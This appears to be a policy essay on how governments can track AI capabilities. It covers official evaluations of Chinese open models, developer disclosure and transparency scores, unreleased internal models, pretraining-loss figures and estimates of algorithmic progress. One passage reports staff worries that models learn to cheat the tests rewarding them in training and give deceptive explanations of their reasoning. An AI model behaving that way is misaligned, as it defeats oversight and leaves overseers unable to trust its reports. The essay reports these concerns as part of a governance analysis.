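GLM-5.2 is about level with the American models on GPQA's science questions but 36 points behind GPT-5.5 on PortBench. One possible reason is that the training data included public questions and their answers. Another is that GPQA is now too easy to show differences between strong models. A tester who has the weights but not the training data can't easily tell how much each contributes.

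Results also depend on how testers use the model. On the mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. It refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but none of the ten tasks CAISI gave it that involved building working attacks on software. CAISI called its findings on misuse a lower bound because it left the model's built-in refusals in place, and anyone who runs the weights can remove them.

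Britain's AISI has found that open models fall further behind on long tasks than on short ones. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Jack Clark, who co-wrote the 2021 monitoring proposal, quotes AISI's results on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The open model GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro, also open, did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker Claude model released seven months before it. The gap looks smaller on a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. Stanford HAI found that the best closed model there was only 3.3% ahead of the best open one in March 2026. An official who relied on the leaderboard would underestimate how far open models trail on the tasks that matter most for security.

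Tests of model weights can also reveal political bias. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking with questions in four languages and found that its Chinese answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English.

The department that runs these official tests of foreign competitors wants American companies to win. When CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the evaluation made clear that "American AI dominates". Because the weights are public, outsiders can repeat many of the tests and check the results. But they can't repeat PortBench, the test on which the official results differ most from the developer's account.

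CAISI publishes its results within weeks of a model's release. Its findings on Kimi K2 Thinking came out 36 days after the release. The GLM-5.2 report is dated 22 days after that model's release, but it cites a stock-market value from nine days after that date, so it probably took about a month. These evaluations don't depend on the White House's voluntary review, which also leaves out Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

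### Chinese open-weight developers

The main Chinese developers of open models are easy to identify. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot want customers, so they publish under their own names. Epoch AI's database has 30 notable Chinese models from 2025 and 50 American ones. A Chinese laboratory that worked for the state and published nothing would probably not be in the database, and download counts and model family trees would not help anyone find it.

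Outsiders have a much harder time learning what these companies put into their models. The published files show how many parameters a model has and how many it uses for each token, but not how many tokens the developer trained it on. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters for each token, so by the 6*ND* approximation each trillion tokens of training takes about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. If a developer keeps its token count secret, an analyst may not know whether to multiply this figure by 10 or by 30. Developers have also become less open about the data itself. In 2022, models whose makers disclosed their training data and made it available accounted for 79.3% of the downloads that Longpre and colleagues examined. By 2025 the share was about 39%.

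When Epoch AI has neither a token count nor hardware details, it infers a model's compute from that of models with similar benchmark scores. This is reasonable for a database, but a government relying on it for early warning would mistake a developer that had found a much more efficient training method for an ordinary developer with more chips.

Stock-market filings provided a better look at two of the companies. MiniMax and Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on compute for research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared those sums with the cost of training the models that the companies had released. They took the FLOP for each model from Epoch AI's database, with ranges where a developer had disclosed too little, and converted it into dollars:

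$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{FLOP}}{\text{peak FLOP per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves in practice. Denain and Wu assumed 15–35% utilisation for pretraining, a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, and Nvidia H800 chips, which can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Under these assumptions, a hypothetical run of 10²⁴ FLOP at 25% utilisation and $2.25 per chip-hour would need about 1.1 million chip-hours and cost roughly $2.5 million. Across the full ranges of utilisation and price, the same run could cost between $1.2 million and $5.6 million. To account for this uncertainty, Denain and Wu drew 50,000 random combinations of the uncertain values. They also matched each period of spending with the models released a quarter later, because companies pay for a model's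 research some months before its release.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% |

An official who perfectly reconstructed the training of every released model would account for only about an eighth of Z.ai's spending on research compute and less than a quarter of MiniMax's. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. Some of that work presumably went into the next generation of models, which governments would most like to know about.

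These shares are rough estimates. MiniMax's depends heavily on the training cost of its video model Hailuo 02, which could have been anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to about 12%. Z.ai's figure includes the computing services it bought but not the hardware it owned. Chips also tend to sit idle more during experiments than during a final run, so the split between the two in dollars differs from the split in FLOP.

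Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can learn from the leaders and so need fewer experiments. MiniMax fits this but Z.ai doesn't, and with only three companies they drew no firm conclusion. They note that Anthropic had accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. If that is correct, MiniMax had an important input that appears neither as compute in its accounts nor in any list of its training data. Anthropic knew about it from records of its own service.

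Moonshot has not listed on a stock market, so nobody has comparable accounts for it. On 16 July 2026 it launched Kimi K3 as a service and promised the weights by 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open language model yet. Six days after the launch, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build it. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* reports that he also said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American export controls bar from China, and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models".

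Moonshot had not publicly responded by 23 July, according to *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026). The Chinese government replied on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026). The ministry said that the accusations "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models themselves, but it did not address the chips.

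The public evidence of distillation comes from K3's own answers and is suggestive at best. K3 sometimes identifies itself as Claude. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, found that it does this in a significant share of answers. But Z.ai's GLM-5 does it too, and Denain and Wu point out that a model could learn to do this from AI-written text on the web. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones, but gave no details. In Shen's (2026) *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, other researchers said that evidence was lacking, and some doubted that Fable, itself a recent release, could have contributed much in so short a time. Anthropic had separately accused Moonshot in February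 of making 3.4 million exchanges with Claude through fake accounts, but even if that is true, it doesn't show that Fable's answers were used to train K3.

The weights are no help at all on the chips. They are a list of numbers, and Moonshot could have produced the same list on chips that it bought, borrowed or rented abroad. What outsiders know comes from journalists and company paperwork:

- The Straits Times carried a Bloomberg report that Moonshot has the use of about 20,000 Nvidia chips through an agreement with Alibaba. It was unclear how many Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the GB300) American officials thought the company had.
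- Bloomberg later found contracts in filings with Chinese regulators. The Standard's *China's Moonshot AI rents Nvidia advanced chips in 432m yuan contracts* describes them as covering 32 servers with B300 chips, another Blackwell model, at a value per server roughly 350% above the going rate in the United States.
- In November, CNBC's sources said that Moonshot had tried to rent Blackwell chips in European data centres, in groups of 8,000 or more. Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia vetados* (2026) adds that two of them thought it mainly wanted the chips to serve users, and that none knew of a completed deal. Moonshot did not answer CNBC's questions.

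None of this confirms what Kratsios said about K3's training. The server contracts date from August, after K3 went on sale, and they covered only 256 chips if each server held the usual eight. But they show that Moonshot had found a way to get restricted chips by the summer, which makes his claim more plausible.

Officials needed much less guesswork to judge K3's ability. AISI had planned to test the model once its weights were public, but it published a first joint assessment with CAISI on 23 July, a week after the launch and before Moonshot's planned release date for the weights. The agencies used ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. NIST reports that K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model at this kind of work. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark two weeks earlier,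 so a difference of two or three points means little. K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious kind of attack, while the best models did so in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

In The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards never stopped it. The network had no defenders, so this doesn't prove that K3 could break into a well-protected company. The way the model was hosted limited the two institutes to a few tests, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone. They could run the remaining tests if they had the weights on their own servers.

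A week is fast, and it was possible even before the weights came out because Moonshot sold access to the model. But that week is counted from the launch, and no public record shows when Moonshot finished training K3. Until 16 July, a foreign government that wanted to know what the model could do had to rely on its intelligence agencies or on what Moonshot said.

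## What leading developers disclose and withhold

The American companies with the strongest models don't release those models' weights. Beyond what the law requires, they decide what to tell the public, even though they build with the same open tools as everyone else. PyTorch's licence, for example, requires users to keep a copyright notice but lets them keep whatever they build private. A company can read every public paper and test the promising ideas on more chips than any university owns, without disclosing which ones worked.

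Public research tends to lag behind the frontier because companies get a university's better training method the day it is published, while outsiders may wait years for a company's method or have to rediscover it. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) recalls OpenAI's Greg Brockman describing a model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, some of the ideas in it went back to 2024, and a government analyst who followed the published literature would probably have missed them.

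### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most systematic record of what companies disclose is an annual index by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, of which 34 cover what goes into a model, 30 the model itself, and 36 its distribution and use. The indicators include whether the company discloses the compute used for the final training run and whether any third party has direct access to the training data. The average score was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

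Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use their models and the economic effects of that use. Training data and compute are the inputs a government would most like to know about. Stanford CRFM's website *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that six companies, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, scored zero for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. IBM scored highest, with 95. It was the only company that described its training data well enough for outsiders to replicate it, and it gave outside bodies such as auditors access to the data.

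The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses and do not build frontier models. The companies that do build them were mostly in the middle or at the bottom. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from a very good one.

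The companies changed less than the fall from 58 to 41 suggests. For 2025, the researchers rewrote the indicators for the first time, making several harder to satisfy and adding new topics such as artificial training data. The set of companies also changed. Only nine were scored in both years, and the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5. Without them the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall.

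Scores also depend on whether companies cooperate. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to write their own transparency reports, and those that agreed published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025 only 30% of the companies they approached agreed, down from 74%. The researchers had to search for information on the other six companies they scored, including Anthropic and Mistral. Mistral's 37-point drop may be partly due to this, because a company that doesn't take part gets no credit for facts it might have disclosed in a report.

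But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10²³ FLOP) but not in 2025, though it still had one of the highest scores. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. British lawmakers complained that Google was late in releasing the documents it had promised for Gemini 2.5. Officials who rely on voluntary disclosure have to expect that a company may stop at any time, possibly without announcing it.

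The five companies with open-weight models scored higher than the eight with closed ones in every part of the index, averaging 50 compared with about 35. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the model the researchers scored for each company.

| Open-weight developer | Model scored | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 |
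| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 66 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 |

Of the five open developers, IBM and AI21 Labs average 81, while the other three, whose models are far more widely used, average 30, which is below the average for closed developers. Without IBM, the open developers' average would have been 39, barely above that of the closed developers. With only five companies, it is hard to say that openness makes developers more forthcoming in general. Releasing weights satisfies one indicator directly and makes a few others easy to satisfy, such as model size, which anyone can read from the files. It doesn't help satisfy the indicators on data sources, energy use or customers.

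The December 2025 edition is still the latest, and the models in it, which also include Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, are now well behind the frontier. The *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), from Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil society groups, is a narrower review of how 13 organisations document the effects of their models after release. It found more public information than ever about how people use AI, but little about how often models cause harm. It also found that developers increasingly share information privately under voluntary commitments and recent laws. A government that receives this information may well know more than it did in 2024, even though the public scores have fallen. Governments that don't receive it know less, as do outside researchers who could check the companies' statements.

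### Unreleased models

The index scores each company on a flagship model already on sale, so even a perfect score would leave out anything the company has not released. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, April 2025) predicted that the most advanced AI systems would first be used inside the companies that built them. The paper called this internal deployment and described it as a main source of both benefits and risks.

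AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary by Acharya and Delaney, gives reasons a company might keep a model to itself. Some of the delay before release is for safety testing, which they welcome. But a model that can do the work of a software engineer or researcher also speeds up the company's own projects, and selling it would give competitors the same help. Google already had a coding assistant, trained on its private data, that only its staff could use. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it also had a model that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and that it would not release for months.

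Acharya and Delaney thought policymakers were "flying blind". They wanted the US government to require companies to report on their most capable internal models, and CAISI to test models earlier in development. They also pointed out that in the months before a model's release, security firms could use it to repair software before attackers had anything as good. A government can plan for this only if it knows the model exists.

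More has since come out about these models, partly through the press. In November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies could safely release their strongest models. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, Axios cited more than two dozen sources. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones. The sources worried that models learn to cheat on the tests that reward them during training, and that the most advanced internal systems give deceptive explanations of their reasoning. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

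Members of Congress reacted to the article at once. In IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn...*, Representative Greg Casar says Americans deserve to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz calls it indefensible to wait until the next year to act. Anonymous sources are good evidence that such worries exist but much weaker evidence of how many people share them, and they give officials nothing to measure.

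Ten days later, Anthropic itself published a chart that included three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, points out that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. If the dates show when Anthropic finished each model, the public learned of the oldest one three or four months after it was finished. CAISI may have known about it sooner.

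Leaving out internal models can also distort estimates of how fast AI is improving. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, spent several months inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's work. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi observes that someone looking only at the released models could argue that progress had continued at its old pace apart from a single jump at Mythos, but that the internal models made the acceleration hard to deny. METR got much closer to the evidence than an ordinary customer could, but Anthropic redacted the report's analysis of possible bottlenecks. The public version therefore lacks some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, and readers cannot check them.

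### The pretraining-loss record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a series of measurements that AI companies normally keep secret. They record pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text before any fine-tuning. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Over a text of *T* tokens, the loss, also called log-perplexity, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

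where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that really did come next. A lower loss means better predictions. With natural logarithms, $e^{-L}$ is the (geometric) average of those probabilities. OpenAI tested its models on code from its own private codebase. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, so it typically gave the right token a probability of 37%. GPT-4 was at 0.91, or 40%.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that a model with a loss of about 0.76 (47%) had begun to solve open problems in mathematics one after another. He expects another set of new abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He proposed that developers agree not to cross certain limits, based partly on loss, until they could monitor their models better. He acknowledged that the figures would help competitors but considered shared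 safety measures more urgent.

People outside OpenAI could test its new models as they came out, but they couldn't see that pretraining loss had begun to fall faster until the company published its figures, nine months after the change began. METR then needed only two days to analyse the figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of the released models, joined where the trend changed. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

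The cause of the change is less clear. OpenAI attributes most of it to long-term research and investment in compute, and only a small part to AI doing some of the research. gw objects that METR should have considered a more ordinary explanation, in which OpenAI had trouble scaling up its pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and caught up quickly using the methods and chips it had built up in the meantime. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses even though OpenAI released them almost three years apart, which fits this explanation well. If gw is right, the steep line is partly a one-off, and a government would be unwise to extend it far into 2027.

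OpenAI used little test data, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape could be an artefact. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if OpenAI did not correct for this, the older part of the curve would look too flat and the acceleration too sharp.

The losses other companies report for their models are usually not comparable with OpenAI's because the companies use different tokenizers and test data. Microsoft is an exception because it uses the same tokenizer and had OpenAI's permission to use the same test set. It reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft suggests that companies could measure loss per byte of text, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer.

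Anyone with the weights of a base model, the version before fine-tuning, can measure its loss on any text without waiting for the developer to disclose it. The start-up Magic did this to compare its own work with the best open models. It reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the compute. A government laboratory could run similar tests on every open base model and keep a record of loss that no company controls, although the record would not include the closed models at the frontier.

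Anthropic replied to OpenAI on 4 December with its own loss curve, going back to the first Claude. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), praised loss as a research tool but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss depends only on pretraining, so the reinforcement learning that follows, which rewards a model for good answers, can make the model much more capable without changing the loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The last column is the score on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests.

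| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Ranking these models by loss would have put GPT-4.5 first, well ahead of o3, which was the most capable. Loss also failed to show the improvement across three versions of Claude Sonnet, which had almost identical losses while their index scores rose from 130 to 140. Kaplan also warned that companies could manipulate the measure once limits depended on it. The loss record is useful evidence about one stage of training, but it would be misleading as a government's only measure of progress.

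Kaplan replied sooner than some people expected. Anthropic had recently gone public, and thezvi had thought securities law might keep it silent until a quiet period ended on 14 December. If it released an important number, investors could also ask why that number had not been in the prospectus. Stock-market rules required MiniMax and Z.ai to reveal their compute spending, but such rules can also make a company more cautious about volunteering technical data.

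On the same day, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some of them much less. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports him saying that outsiders had generally overestimated the figure, and that developers usually keep it secret for competitive reasons. This upper limit for "most" models corrects the outsiders' guesses but doesn't reveal how much compute any particular model took. OpenAI has been similarly selective about disclosing how much of its research is now done by AI agents, although its *Research acceleration* (2026) says that the law should require companies to report on this.

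### The cryptography notice

Companies sometimes have good reason to tell a government about a discovery but withhold the details from everyone else. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, of 5 December 2026, announced that while testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first, and they did not publicly name the algorithms or describe their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers.

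American officials had already started to act. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that on 2 December the NSA urged the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to the new standards. *AI #197* (thezvi) mentions a joint statement by the NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency and the White House's cyber director, and another in which eight companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, called for a rapid transition. The US government learned about a dangerous ability of unreleased models before the public did, and had some time to prepare. A transparency index would still give Anthropic and OpenAI little credit for this, because they withheld nearly everything of technical interest.

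It learned this because two companies chose to report their findings. The Americans briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. A government that received no briefing had only the public statements, which included advice to replace older cryptography quickly but no information about which of its systems were most exposed.

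## How better shared algorithms weaken compute as a signal

Many proposals for monitoring AI start with computing power because a company can keep a model's size, data and training method secret but can't easily hide the building where it trains the model. But better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with fewer chips, and once researchers publish those algorithms, everyone can use them.

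### The case for watching compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons why governments can monitor and control compute more easily than data, algorithms or trained models. One is that large-scale compute is easy to detect. A cluster for frontier training has tens of thousands of chips, uses as much electricity as tens of thousands of American homes and sits in a data centre that can cover several football fields. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. Another reason is that compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Nobody can stop others from using a published algorithm, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method.

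Officials can measure compute by counting chips and looking up their speed, but they have no comparable way to measure a research team's skill. The chip supply chain is also concentrated, with one company making most of the world's advanced AI chips and a few firms dominating chip design and the machines that print the smallest circuits.

Sastry and colleagues did not think this would reveal everything. An owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, although nobody is known to have done so with an AI supercomputer. Even when officials find a data centre, they can't tell from outside which models it holds. A count of its chips mostly gives them an upper limit on how much computation the owner could have used for training. At 25% utilisation, 20,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second perform about 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. In that time, their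 owner could have trained a model on the scale of Llama 3.1, but not one that needed ten times as much computation.

The usual estimate of a particular model's training compute is again C ≈ 6ND. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is less than a tenth of the compute for Llama 3.1, which Meta had released five months earlier and which did worse on most benchmarks. More recently, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 but beats it on a range of tests. An official who knew only the compute behind these models would have overrated the weaker one in both cases. To infer ability from compute, officials also need to know how efficiently developers use it, which changes every year.

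### How fast the requirement falls

Suppose that it takes $C_0$ FLOP to train a model with some ability today, and that better methods divide the requirement by *g* each year. After *t* years, the requirement is

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{g^t}$$

and the time until it has fallen to some lower amount *C* is

$$t = \frac{\ln(C_0/C)}{\ln g}$$

According to *The Closing Window*, published estimates of *g* range from 3 to 60. An ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in about 2.1 years if *g* is 3, and in about 7 months if *g* is 60. The last column of the table shows how many chips of the kind described above would be needed to supply the compute in 90 days at 25% utilisation. The original run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 51,000 chips.

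| Yearly gain *g* | Time from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP | Requirement after two years | Chips needed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5,700 |
| 6 | 15 months | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,400 |
| 10 | 12 months | 10²⁴ FLOP | 510 |
| 20 | 9 months | 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 130 |
| 60 | 7 months | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP | 14 |

An eight-chip server draws about 10 kilowatts, so 5,700 chips need about 7 megawatts before cooling, which still requires a facility with a substantial power connection. Fourteen chips fit into two servers, which could stand in an ordinary office building. Whether compute remains a usable sign of a given ability for two years therefore depends almost entirely on *g*. The formula also holds only if *g* stays the same for years and is the same for large and small training runs, and both assumptions are doubtful.

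### How researchers estimate the rate

The figure of 3 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on a few standard texts, including Wikipedia articles, and started from a known scaling law:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *L* is the loss, *E* is the part of it that no model can remove, and the other terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. Ho and colleagues then let parameters and tokens count for more each year, so that one token in 2023 could count as much as several in 2012, and estimated the yearly rates that best fit the data. They compared about 90 versions of this equation by how well each predicted results left out of the fit. In the version they preferred, the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months,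 which makes *g* about 2.7. Their confidence interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to values of *g* from roughly 5.3 down to 1.8.

The figure of 60 comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which applies a simpler method to models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability on an index of benchmarks, it picks out the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them, and draws a line through them. The slope of the line is the rate of progress at that level. The median slope gives a *g* of 16, and a subjectively weighted average gives 60. The paper's forecast for the following year is lower, at about 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

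Trend lines for algorithmic progress often rest on a handful of models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* shows how misleading this can be with the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Extending that one-month gain over a year would imply that compute efficiency improves by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

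Statistical models have a different weakness, which is easiest to see in the work of Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale of ability, and then related each model's score *S* to its training compute:

$$S = k \ln C + b$$

The constant *k* is the return on extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of

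$$g = e^{\Delta b/k}$$

Because *k* is in the exponent, a modest error in it changes *g* greatly. Estimating *k* requires data on models of different sizes that one developer trained with the same recipe, and there was enough data for only three such families, all of them Meta's. With Llama 2, *k* is 0.20 and *g* is about 4. With Llama 3.1, *k* is 0.12 and *g* is about 20. The average over the three families gives a *g* of 6, and the full range is 1 to 50.

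The estimates also differ because they measure different things. Ho's 2024 estimate covers pretraining only, while the later ones include some of the gains from post-training, such as teaching models to reason at length before answering. None captures those gains fully, because developers publish little about how much compute post-training takes. Benchmarks can exaggerate progress if developers train for the tests. Statistical models usually assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. According to a critique that Epoch AI mentions, correcting this assumption could reduce the 2024 estimate by up to a factor of nine.

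*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates with halving times between 6 and 8 months. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because one is the 2024 estimate, another is a guess by Dario Amodei, and the third is based on the prices of open models. Epoch AI's own best guess is that *g* is about 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

An official worried about older abilities spreading should probably plan for the faster rates. MIRI's figure concerns "catch-up" progress, or how fast the compute needed to repeat an earlier result falls. The *Rosetta Stone* estimate leaves out distilled models, because much of their ability comes from a larger model whose compute isn't counted. Leaving them out makes sense for measuring scientific progress, but it makes little difference to a government whether a developer saved compute with a better algorithm, cleaner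 data or another model's answers.

Evidence also suggests that *g* depends on the size of the training run. The 2024 data imply that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the sources of this gain. They removed improvements from a small modern transformer, one at a time and in combination, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. Even with others they knew only from the literature, the total reduction for small training runs was less than a factor of 100.

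Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the rest to two changes that help more as training runs grow. One is the switch to transformers from an older network design called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage was about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. The other, known as Chinchilla scaling, is a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. When they extrapolate to the compute typical of notable models in 2023, which was well below that of the largest runs, the two changes account for 88% of the gain they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

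If this is right, Google has gained far more from a decade of published research than a hobbyist with a few chips has. A hundredfold gain over eleven years is about 1.5-fold a year, so the compute needed for an ability would fall more slowly as it got smaller, and the bottom row of the table would be too pessimistic. But the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI objects that the results are extrapolated over about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also didn't test better training data or post-training, which may explain much of the progress since 2023.

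### Whether the frontier stays in view

Efficiency gains help the largest developers too. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown used this to explain why monitoring large clusters could remain worthwhile. They adapted an argument about data from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker et al., 2020). As costs fall, more people can afford a given level of performance, which is called the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to a certain accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Everyone also gets a better model for the same money, which is called the performance effect.

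Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual, whose budgets each stay constant from year to year. As efficiency improves, the large investor is the first to train a model with a new ability. The company gets there later and the individual later still, and by then the large investor has a better model. New abilities, including dangerous ones, would therefore appear first in the clusters that officials can see most easily.

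By the earlier formula, a developer with a thousandth of the leader's compute reaches the leader's present ability after ln 1000 / ln *g* years. That is 6.3 years if *g* is 3, three years if it is 10, and 1.7 years if it is 60. Officials could use this delay to prepare defences. Pilz and colleagues warn that this may not work in biology, where even a much better model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one designed.

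In practice, the delay often ends much sooner because developers release their models' weights. In the example, everyone must train their own model, but Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that this changes once a leader publishes its weights. Whatever *g* is, anyone can download the best open models, which are only months behind the best closed ones.

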